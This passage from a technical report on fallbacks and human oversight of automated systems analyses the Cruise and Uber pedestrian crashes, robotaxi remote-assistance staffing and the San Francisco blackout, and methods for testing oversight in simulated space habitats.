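Ohi and colleagues call the approach "data-driven", and their main lesson is that it can produce complex behaviour when the schedule leaves little opportunity to update the flight software. Engineers can change the data that describe a response without changing the program. But a mistake in the data can be as dangerous as a mistake in the program, so the data need the same review. Testing each behaviour separately is also not enough, because the planner may combine behaviours in an order that nobody has tested. NASA paused Gateway before this response could be used in flight.

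### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A fallback can also turn an accident into a worse one. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her while pulling over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated on Cruise's behalf, and its report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two documents:

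| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 s | The car's software commands it to brake and steer away |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again in order to pull over |
| 5.8 s | The software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and orders a stop |
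| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

The car detected the pedestrian long before the collision and classified her correctly. It also tracked the Nissan. The software checked whether either of them would cross the car's path, but not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the car hit her, and then braked for an object it could not identify.

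Exponent calculated that the software could have avoided the collision only if it had commanded the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment the pedestrian landed in the car's lane. It concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical, arguing that the software should have slowed down because a pedestrian was stranded and then struck in the next lane. Moving again was a separate mistake, and Exponent agrees that an attentive human driver would not have made it.

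That decision resulted from two errors. The software worked out where the car had been hit from the position it had been tracking just before impact. The car's body blocked most of the pedestrian from the lidars, the laser sensors used for this task, leaving only a raised leg visible towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision, although she was in front of the car. It treated side collisions as less severe, and in this case responded by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

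The second error was in the map, which had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place. The car was already in that lane and could have stayed there, but because of the error, the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop.

Cruise's software treated everything it hit that was not a motor vehicle as though it might be a person, so its failure to recognise the object as a pedestrian did not affect the choice of manoeuvre. This precaution was sensible, but it did not help because the software had the pedestrian's location wrong. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs under the car but never classified or tracked them.

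The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement and made one wheel spin. The mismatch between that wheel and the others triggered a different fallback, meant for faults in the car. Without that fallback, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

Cruise had five levels of fallback for such faults, from finishing the day's work to stopping quickly in the lane, depending on how well the car could still drive. On 2 October the car could drive normally, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault that had contributed to the crash. The software misjudged what was around and beneath the car, which the levels did not measure.

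Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds of the impact, but it had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving and was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that after any collision a car wait briefly for remote assistance, and not move until its software knows where every nearby person is, including anyone underneath. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly after a crash because the public had criticized robotaxis for blocking traffic.

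The risk comparison above supports waiting. With a working car and a clear shoulder, pulling over had a risk of 20 in a million. If there is even a 1% chance that somebody is under the car and would be seriously injured if it moved, that risk rises to about 10,000 in a million. Stopping in the lane has a risk of 5 in a million per minute, so it would be safer unless help took more than about 33 hours to arrive.

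Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of its driving software and estimates that a collision similar to the one on 2 October, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is extremely rare for one car, but 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would have one such collision every three and a half months to three years. The updated software would have kept the car stationary after the 2 October collision.

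Koopman advises readers to assume that both investigation documents present Cruise in the best possible light, because Cruise commissioned them and parts of the technical analysis are redacted. Even so, the documents' account of the manoeuvre is fairly convincing because it is unfavourable to the company.

### What became of Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying in part that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video but had not told them what it contained, and that connection problems had probably kept some of them from seeing it properly. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension. The company said its chief executive and several other leaders had left.

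Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The US road-safety regulator imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reporting (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). In December 2024, General Motors decided to stop funding the robotaxi business (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*).

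### What rules require of a minimal risk condition

The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that SAE's J3016 standard defines this as a stable, stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash and that, despite the name, the risk does not have to be the lowest possible. The car met that definition when it first stopped with the pedestrian underneath, and again when it stopped six metres further on.

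Binding rules often allow a simple stop. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a car whose driver does not take over turns on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping from 130 km/h at that limit takes about nine seconds and 163 metres, and can leave the car stationary in a lane with moving traffic. California requires driverless cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if their automation fails. BSI Flex 188 is more useful to a designer because it also covers the risk of the manoeuvre, but it is guidance, not law.

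A company can therefore comply with a requirement to reach a minimal risk condition and still have a dangerous fallback. Whoever approves the design should ask for evidence about the manoeuvre as well as the final state, including what happens if the software is wrong about its surroundings.

### Judging a fallback

A fallback should be independent of whatever has failed. Suppose a main system fails on one mission in 1,000, and its backup fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail on one mission in 100,000. If a tenth of the main system's failures come from a power fault that also disables the backup, both will fail on about one mission in 9,000. The fallback has to be independent in its information as well as its equipment. Cruise's software chose to pull over because it had a wrong position, and the pullover then relied on that same position.

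People or the machine must also be able to reach the fallback from the worst state in which they might need it. A second module 200 metres across the lunar surface is a good refuge during a slow failure, but if putting on spacesuits takes an hour, it is no use during the leak described earlier, which leaves 31 minutes. A reviewer should therefore calculate whether people can reach the refuge in time during the fastest failure it is supposed to cover.

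The fallback then has to last until help arrives or people have fixed the problem. In the 100-cubic-metre cabin, four people add 0.7 mmHg of carbon dioxide an hour. In a sealed refuge of 20 cubic metres, they would add 3.5 mmHg an hour. Carbon dioxide would pass NASA's limit of 3 mmHg in about 50 minutes, and after about two hours it would reach the level at which MacCallum expected health problems. If repairs could take a day, the refuge needs its own means of removing carbon dioxide for at least that long.

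Finally, the system needs a way back to normal operation. Auto GCAS can return control within seconds because the pilot is usually able to fly. The power controller in NASA's simulated habitat could put equipment back into service once the fault was gone. Under HR-39, NASA's guidance for crewed spacecraft, recovery from an error must not itself lead to a hazard, so designers have to analyse the restart as carefully as the shutdown. They also need to know how many machines operators might have to release at once, since a city-wide blackout can stall many robotaxis together.

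After a collision, a remote operator may not be able to see enough to decide whether the car can safely move. In San Francisco, emergency workers reached the Cruise car about eight minutes after the crash and asked its remote staff to keep it still while they freed the pedestrian. A car that has hit something it cannot identify should stay where it is until a person has checked underneath.

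## Staffing the oversight and keeping people able to intervene

Most fallbacks end with a machine waiting for a person. Somebody then has to be on duty, work out what has happened, and know how to deal with it. This gets harder as machines become more reliable, because the people who oversee them get less practice and have less reason to pay attention.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

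*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants, describes the job that automation leaves to people. The operator has to check that the automatic system is working and, if it isn't, call a more experienced colleague or take over.

People are bad at watching for rare problems. *Ironies of automation* (Colyer, 2020) quotes Bainbridge's conclusion from earlier studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Improving the machine makes the job duller. Suppose a test car averages 20 mph and needs its human driver to intervene once every 200 miles, or every ten hours. If engineers made the car 100 times better, the driver would wait 1,000 hours between interventions, which is about six months of full-time work.

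Automation bias, or too much trust in automated output, can make people careless when they review plans. It can also lead overseers to miss a problem because no alarm has sounded. For example, an astronaut who has relied on a leak detector for two years may assume that a faint hiss comes from a fan if the detector hasn't gone off.

People who leave the work to a machine also lose situational awareness, their understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the program failed, people with poorer awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to people passively receiving answers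 instead of working on the problem themselves.

Operators also lose physical skills they don't use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators changed a plant's output smoothly with very few actions, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for a year may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over after the automation has failed. Strauch (2017), who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, concluded that the problems Bainbridge raised were still unresolved after 35 years of research and accident investigations.

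### The Uber test-vehicle death of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber SUV testing self-driving software killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The software was driving, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down for a long time towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the investigators' finding that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. At the road's 45 mph limit, a car travels about 113 metres in that time. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the tyres grip well, the car can stop in about 60 metres. An attentive operator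 might therefore have prevented the collision, if she could have seen the pedestrian from far enough away in the dark.

The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes when the vehicle hit the pedestrian, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. A company therefore can't assume that the first half hour of monitoring is safe, especially if the operator has something distracting to look at.

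The NTSB's finding on the cause centered on the operator's inattention, but Uber had also removed safeguards against it. Streetsblog USA reports that the company had cut its test staff from two people per car to one five months earlier, and had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking because it was incompatible with the self-driving system. Investigators found that the Arizona test team had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. A second person might have noticed that the operator was looking down. Without that person or the automatic braking, little protected the pedestrian once the software and the operator had both failed.

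### Remote assistance and remote driving

Robotaxi companies have moved most of their human helpers out of the car. In remote assistance, a distant person advises the car, which keeps control of its own motion, while in remote driving the person controls the motion directly.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied that Aurora's self-driving trucks accept only information and advice. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely. The letters from Waymo and Tesla describe two quite different arrangements:

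| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Normal help | Answers a question or suggests a path, which the car can reject | Gives advice, changes the route, or orders a short, slow movement |
| Direct control by a person | Not used | Last resort, for a short time |
| Condition for taking control | – | Car at 2 mph or less |
| Top speed under direct control | – | 10 mph (16 km/h) |

Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped on a fast road next to the shoulder, a specially trained agent could move it off the road at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used this tool outside training.

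At both companies, helpers respond to requests and do not continuously watch a particular car. This avoids much of the vigilance problem that Uber's operator faced, but a helper starts with no knowledge of the situation and may have only seconds to understand it. The arrangement also depends on setting the right threshold for when the car requests help.

Communication delay matters much more in remote driving. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels about 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph and 4.7 metres at 35 mph, so Tesla's speed limit is a sensible precaution. Waymo reports median one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its US agents and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. These delays are less worrying when agents only give advice, because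 the car keeps braking and steering itself while it waits.

### Three crashes under remote control

Tesla has reported at least three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In July 2025 in Austin, Texas, a car would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board requested help. Electrek (2026) reports that the remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph.

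In January 2026, also in Austin, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator took over after the car had stopped. According to the copy of Tesla's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the operator then drove straight into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front-left wing and tyre. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither car was carrying passengers.

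The third crash was in Houston, where the car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. The remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*).

All three speeds were within Tesla's limit, which reduced the damage but did not prevent the crashes. A car moving at 9 mph has about one-eleventh the energy it has at 30 mph. Electrek counts 22 Tesla crash reports of this type, so remote operators were driving in about one in seven, a striking share for something Tesla calls a rare last resort. However, Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often a takeover ends in a crash. Operators also take over in places where the software has already failed and any driver might have trouble.

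### A wrong answer about a school bus

Advice can also go wrong. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and three other vehicles then passed the bus.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a stopped automated car whose software asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car set off again and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus, including the automated car, so five human drivers broke the same law. Nobody crashed. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not explain why the helper gave the wrong answer.

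It seems unlikely that the helper lacked a US driving licence, since they were in the United States, or that they had an outdated picture, since the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. Markey's office has raised both possibilities.

His office has a stronger point about safeguards. All seven companies had assured him that their cars would not act on dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and refuse to drive into an object, but it has more difficulty checking the answer to a factual question, because the software sends such a question only when it cannot answer it confidently itself.

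The software could still combine the answer with its own evidence. Suppose it was 90% sure that the signals were on, and helpers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

(0.9 × 0.02)/(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

These figures are invented, but they show that one helper's answer may not justify driving past a bus that is loading children. Waiting longer would cause little harm, so the car could stay put until a second helper agreed after looking at a different camera view.

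Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because its cars were passing school buses. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem, and expects the NTSB's final report to take one to two years.

### How many helpers a fleet needs

The average number of busy helpers is

busy helpers = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per answer

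If each car in a fleet of 3,000 sends two requests an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the fleet generates 6,000 requests an hour. Answering them takes 50 hours of work, so an average of 50 helpers are busy at any time.

Exactly 50 helpers would not be enough, because requests arrive irregularly. A standard queueing formula, Erlang C, gives the waiting times if requests arrive at random and independently, and if the time to answer varies randomly around 30 seconds:

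| Helpers on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 84% | 25 seconds |
| 55 | 38% | 2 seconds |
| 60 | 12% | 0.4 seconds |
| 70 | 0.5% | Less than 0.01 seconds |

A modest reserve is therefore very effective on an ordinary day. But if something makes every car send six requests an hour instead of two, the fleet needs 150 helpers. A staff of 70 can answer 8,400 of the 18,000 requests each hour, leaving 9,600 unanswered.

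The backlog's growth would soon slow, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If every car stops until it gets an answer, about a third of the fleet would be stopped after ten minutes. That share would level off at a little over half, with each car waiting about 11 minutes for an answer and then driving for about ten before its next request.

The staff of 70 is realistic. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeats the figures from Waymo's letter, so there is no independent count. Not every agent can answer every request, because Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request. NASA needs about the same number of flight controllers over a day to support one space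 station.

The request rates above are only illustrations. Waymo keeps the real rate confidential and argues that the number of requests reveals little, because the car resolves the vast majority itself before anyone answers. That is a reasonable argument about how well the cars drive, but to judge whether there are enough helpers, a regulator needs the rate, the time per answer and the size of the worst surge. Every company that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often its helpers intervene. According to Futurism, the engineering professor Missy Cummings believes the companies are hiding these figures because the numbers would show how limited the cars are.

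### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A surge of this kind happened when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a helper before crossing and wait until they get it.

The timeline comes from Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission:

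| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Cars begin to detect dark signals and cross them without notable problems |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the recall of its cars |
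| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Some cars waited for answers at junctions where the traffic lights were out, which added to the congestion. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company recorded as needing outside help. Walford's account gives a figure of nearly 1,600 stalled cars, apparently because it counts each stop as a separate car. Waymo says that not all of the stops were at dark signals. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to collect it. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved by hand.

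Cars can overwhelm the helpers by requesting confirmation at even a small share of dark signals. Suppose 800 cars are in the blackout, and the other 2,200 in the fleet each send two requests an hour as usual. Those usual requests keep about 37 of the 70 helpers busy. The remaining 33 can answer about 4,000 requests an hour, or five for each car in the blackout. If each of those cars crosses one dark signal a minute, they would reach that limit by requesting confirmation at one signal in 12.

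This is also why the reserve in the Erlang table would not have helped. The formula assumes that requests are independent, but a blackout makes hundreds of cars request help for the same reason at once. If the whole fleet shares one pool of helpers, cars in other cities will wait longer too.

Waymo has since made two changes to shorten the queue. An automatic alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals spike, so they should be able to react in less than 55 minutes. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there enough information to cross with fewer requests. The company said it introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

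Cummings and Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, think the problem is broader. In a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail, Cummings calls for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup operations for a catastrophic failure. Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the companies could handle an earthquake. Both want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules needed to address.

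Waymo's fixes are well suited to another blackout, but Koopman's objection still stands. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, and a blackout marker does not indicate which bridges are safe. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact, but after an earthquake, hundreds of parked cars could still obstruct ambulances.

### Handling a surge

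The simplest remedy is spare staff. Keeping 150 people on duty for a fleet that normally needs 50 would cover the surge in the example, but each would be busy only a third of the time and would get bored again. Keeping the extra people on call at home avoids this, but they are little use if they take half an hour to start work, because the queue in the example forms within ten minutes. Waymo told Markey that it can deploy additional agents when needed, but did not say how fast.

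A company can also reduce the number of cars on the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its helpers are, and told Markey that it will make fewer cars available, bring in more helpers or transfer work to another centre if necessary. Withdrawing cars works only if they can get out of the way without help, because a car that needs advice to leave a junction stays in the queue for help even after the company has stopped taking passengers.

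Priority rules make better use of the same staff. Suppose a third of the requests in the surge of 18,000 an hour come from cars that are blocking traffic or carrying a distressed passenger. If helpers always take these first, the average wait for an urgent request is under two seconds, even with all 70 helpers busy. Everyone else waits much longer. A car may fail to detect that its request is urgent, for example if an ambulance is stuck three vehicles behind it, so police and fire crews need a way to raise a car's priority themselves.

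Improving the machines so that they need help less often can reduce the helpers' workload. At Motional, another robotaxi company, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote requests in 2022 and now account for about 6%, after engineers improved the car's ability to change lanes and avoid obstacles. These figures are shares of all requests, so they do not show how far the total fell. The remaining requests may also be harder. If the number of requests halves but each takes 90 seconds instead of 30, the helpers have 50% more work.

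Waymo's blackout marker goes further by replacing thousands of human decisions with one. If the marker is wrong, every car in the region will act on the same mistake. Like an approved plan, it should have an expiry time and stated assumptions, such as that the signals are dark and not flashing red.

The evidence for these measures is limited. The queueing results follow from arithmetic if the assumptions about demand are right. Most of the other evidence comes from companies describing their own practices, and none of them gave Markey a before-and-after test of how those practices performed in a surge.

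### Keeping people alert and in practice

The companies' letters show little agreement about how long a helper should work:

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and further breaks, away from the desk |
| May Mobility | About 8 hours | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus lunch |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus lunch |
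| Waymo | About 9 hours | Agents can log out when tired |

May Mobility's 75 minutes is more than twice the half hour that Bainbridge gave for watching a quiet display, but the two are not quite comparable, because a helper who answers a question every minute or two has plenty to do. Bainbridge's limit matters more at night or in a small fleet, when requests are rare. Managers could then rotate people between answering requests, reviewing recorded trips and training, so that nobody spends a whole shift waiting. The workload scores in the robot experiment described earlier also suggest that a job without alerts is not necessarily restful.

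Rotation does not preserve skills that people hardly ever use. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week. If the fleet has one serious collision a week and any of these people might handle it, each will deal with one about every six years. If 30 specialists handle all the collisions, each will get one about every seven months. Waymo has a specialist team, based entirely in the United States, that responds to collisions and works with the police. But a disaster that caused 50 collisions at once would overwhelm such a team.

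Drills can supply the missing experience. Waymo trains its agents partly on recordings of real events and requires them to requalify every six months. May Mobility turns requests that a helper handled badly into training simulations. Both methods teach people about events that have already happened. Waymo's agents could have practised for dark traffic signals by replaying real junctions, but only a drill that sent everyone ten times the usual number of requests would have revealed the queue. Exercises can expose such gaps before a real emergency, as the ISS team found in 2013 when it simulated venting both ammonia loops.

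People also need regular manual practice at skills like steering a rover or balancing a power supply. Practising on the real machine gives the best feedback, but a mistake can cause damage. To limit this risk, an operator could run the system by hand for an hour each week under runtime assurance, with the monitor set to intervene if needed. If the monitor intervenes more often over the months, the operator needs more practice.

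### A small crew on a long mission

A habitat crew cannot use most of the methods that work for a fleet. A company with 300 helpers can replace someone who is tired and call in others during a surge. Four astronauts on the way to Mars have no replacements, and they also have to sleep, exercise and repair things. If one of them always had to watch the life-support displays, each would be on watch for six hours every day and would watch poorly for most of it. Software therefore has to do the routine monitoring and alert or wake the crew when it finds a problem.

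A habitat's workload is also less even than a large fleet's. In a large fleet, many small requests average out on most days, so managers can work out staffing from the rate. A habitat may go for months with no urgent problem and then produce 30 alarms from a single fault, as in the cooling-loop scenario. Unlike Waymo, the crew cannot suspend service when this happens, so buffers and automatic responses have to limit how much work reaches them at once.

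Astronauts also get less routine practice than robotaxi helpers, who answer similar questions every day. An astronaut may need a repair procedure only once, two years after learning it. A monthly drill would add 36 practice incidents to the five or so urgent ones expected on a three-year mission, so most of the crew's experience would come from practice. Mission control can design the drills and comment on the results despite the communication delay, because neither task is urgent. The displays must clearly mark simulated alarms so that nobody dismisses a real one as part of a drill.

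At least two people should be able to do each vital task, in case one is ill or outside. That doesn't help at night if everyone sleeps at the same time. Staggered sleep keeps somebody awake to respond, but it reduces the time the crew spend together and may disturb their rest. If the most urgent failures leave enough time for a sleeping crew to wake and act, or if software can contain them, the crew can keep the same hours. Otherwise someone needs to be awake at all times, with useful work to do besides watching a screen.

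## Testing whether the oversight works

Buffers, thresholds, fallbacks and duty rosters are based on predictions about what machines and people will do in an emergency, and someone has to test those predictions before lives depend on them.

### Testing the machine and testing the whole arrangement

A supplier's bench test of a leak detector won't show whether a sleeping astronaut will wake, understand the alarm and reach the next module in time. Suppose the supplier truthfully reports that the detector sounds for 99% of leaks. If the crew correctly diagnose 90% of those, and reach safety in time in 95% of the cases they diagnose, the whole arrangement works for about 85% of leaks.

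Separate tests can also miss how the parts affect each other, as with the misleading pressure rise during the 2015 ammonia alarm. Lin and Logsdon (2026) warn in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy* that evidence about an AI model does not automatically extend to the full autonomous system. Adding overseers makes the system differ even more from what the model's developers tested. A test of the oversight therefore needs the real displays, the real communication delay, and no more people than will be on duty.

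### What to measure

Five measurements cover most of what an overseer has to do:

| Measure | How to record it | Example of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Start the clock when the fault begins, even if the alarm comes later | The alarm sounds after 1 minute, but nobody wakes for 12 |
| Correct diagnosis | Compare the cause people name with the real one | The crew reset a sensor during a real leak |
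| Time to a safe state | Stop the clock when everyone is safe and the machine is stable | The last person arrives after the air has become too thin |
| Needless interventions | Include runs with no fault, or with only a broken sensor | The crew vent a healthy cooling loop |
| Recovery from a wrong intervention | Mislead the overseers and time how long they take to correct the mistake | The crew seal the wrong module and stop checking the pressure |

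Averages can hide a fatal result. If nine crews reach safety in 10 minutes and the tenth takes 40, the average is 13 minutes. That is well within a 25-minute limit, even though the tenth crew would have been too late. Testers should report the slowest times as well as the average.

Researchers often add questionnaires about workload, awareness and trust. These can show that people are close to their limit before their performance suffers, but a crew can feel confident and still be wrong.

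### NASA's delayed-communication experiments

The simulated NASA missions with delayed messages, mentioned earlier, tested people, tools and communication links together. They took place in May and June 2012 in the Deep Space Habitat, a mock-up at Johnson Space Center. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes four crews, each made up of three experienced trainers or flight controllers and a commander who was an astronaut and had flown in space. A ground team with eight positions supported them.

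Each run had a two-hour schedule of 12 activities, such as replacing air filters, testing soil, filling a water tank and inspecting the outside of the habitat with a camera. Messages took 1.2, 5, 50 or 300 seconds each way. At the longest delay, a question and its answer took at least ten minutes.

Some runs went to plan. In others, the test staff introduced two failures. At 30 minutes they forced a valve in a simulated water system fully open, and at 75 minutes they cut off a power converter while its switch still appeared to be on. Neither cause was obvious, so people had to run checks to find them. In a third kind of run, a crew member acted out a medical emergency.

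The crews first worked with tools like those on the ISS: voice links, simple limit alarms and static documents. They later repeated the same combinations of delay and scenario using text messaging, software that diagnosed electrical faults and recommended procedures, and electronic procedures that let the ground team follow the crew's progress.

NASA set aside the results for the shortest delays because differences in training could also explain them. That left 20 runs, five with each set of tools at each of the two longer delays, 50 and 300 seconds. Participants rated their workload on a scale of 1 to 10, where 3 or less is satisfactory. With the ISS-style tools, the crews' average rose from 3.25 at 50 seconds to 4.1 at 300 seconds. With the new tools, the average did not rise and may have fallen slightly.

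The busiest flight controllers' workload rose with the delay whichever tools they used. Their workload was lower with the new tools, but both differences fell just short of statistical significance. Some controllers said the new tools also created work, because they had to watch two text windows as well as listen to the voice links.

Crews completed only about one fewer activity with a 300-second delay than with a 50-second delay, and the new tools made no clear difference. Frank and colleagues suggest that participants had spare capacity and tried harder. The habitat's systems were much simpler than a real spacecraft's, and participants rated the realism at 3.1 out of 5. The researchers concluded that the experiment had underestimated the effect of delay, particularly for dangerous failures. A test of oversight should therefore get harder until performance suffers, so that it reveals where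 the limit is.

Another weakness is that the crews used the new tools second, so practice may account for some of the improvement, although it does not easily explain why the benefit to crews was greatest at the longer delay. The crews also got all the tools at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Designers most need to know how quickly and correctly people diagnosed the failures, but the main findings cover only workload, coordination, communication and completed activities.

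### Newer results

Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) later tested the short delays that NASA had to set aside. In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, they randomly assigned novices to learn stitching from a remote instructor with almost no delay or with a 4-second delay. The delayed group took longer over five stitches, but the difference had shrunk by the fifth. Quality was the same in both groups, though instructors reported a higher workload with the delay. As in the habitat, people maintained quality by working harder, on a task that gave them time to do so.

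Results from novices may not apply to trained crews. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, 2022) describes a test of software that helps astronauts diagnose faults in life-support equipment. Each participant used a virtual model of a NASA habitat and tried to resolve five faults with the assistant and five without it. Texas A&M Engineering reports that the participants, all graduate students, resolved more faults with the assistant, in less time and with less mental effort.

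The researchers then tried the assistant in HERA, the real NASA habitat on which the virtual one was based. Eight crews of four, including engineers and pilots, each spent 45 days there, and the assistant made no significant difference to how quickly they resolved faults. Daniel Selva, who led the research, thinks the crews' greater training and experience partly explain why the result differed from the laboratory test. The assistant may still be useful to professionals, but a designer relying on the laboratory test alone would have expected too much of it.

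Longer simulations can show how performance changes as people get tired or forget their training. In NASA's CHAPEA Mission 2, four people have lived in a simulated Mars habitat for a year. NASA says their messages typically took 3 to 23 minutes, and that they had no contact for two weeks around the midpoint. The mission also includes equipment failures, and measurements of how the crew handled them would be valuable because a two-hour run cannot show what people remember after months without practice.

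### Injecting faults into a simulated habitat

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see what happens. The jammed valve in the 2012 experiments was one example. Some hazards, such as a fire in an occupied habitat, are too dangerous to create, so testers need to simulate them.

Vaccino, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *HabSim*, describe a computer model of a lunar habitat. A fire spreads through its subsystems as follows:

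1. The tester chooses where and when the fire starts and how severe it is, on a scale from 1 (no disruption) to 5.
2. Equations calculate how the fire changes the temperature and pressure in the habitat's two zones.
3. The model converts the temperature into a damage level for each component. For example, batteries suffer the least damage between −1 and 30°C and the most at 50°C or above.
4. Damaged fans and compressors become less efficient, so the cooling system draws more power.
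5. Detection software compares sensor readings with their normal ranges and marks each component as healthy or damaged.
6. A "damaged" mark sends a simulated person or robot to put out the fire or make repairs, at a speed the tester has chosen.

The damage levels change in jumps, which makes the model fast but means that it does not accurately reproduce gradual deterioration. One published run went like this:

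| Time from start | Event |
|---|---|
| 300 s | A fire starts in zone 2 |
| 350 s | Zone 2 becomes too hot for the crew |
| 600 s | The fan and compressor lose more efficiency |
| About 850 s | The detection software reports a problem |
| 900 s | Firefighting begins, and heat cuts the batteries' efficiency by 60% |
| 1,100 s | The batteries regain their efficiency |
| 1,700 s | The habitat is back to normal |

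The software detected the fire about eight minutes after the zone had become unsafe. In a real design, that delay alone would be a reason to add a smoke detector. The exact times are less reliable, because the model represents a habitat at one-fifth scale and the paper gives two different speeds for the fire's spread.

Vaccino and colleagues then ran 100 fires, combining ten rates of spread with ten detection times. They judged the results by the response margin:

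response margin = 1 − (time to control the hazard / time until permanent damage)

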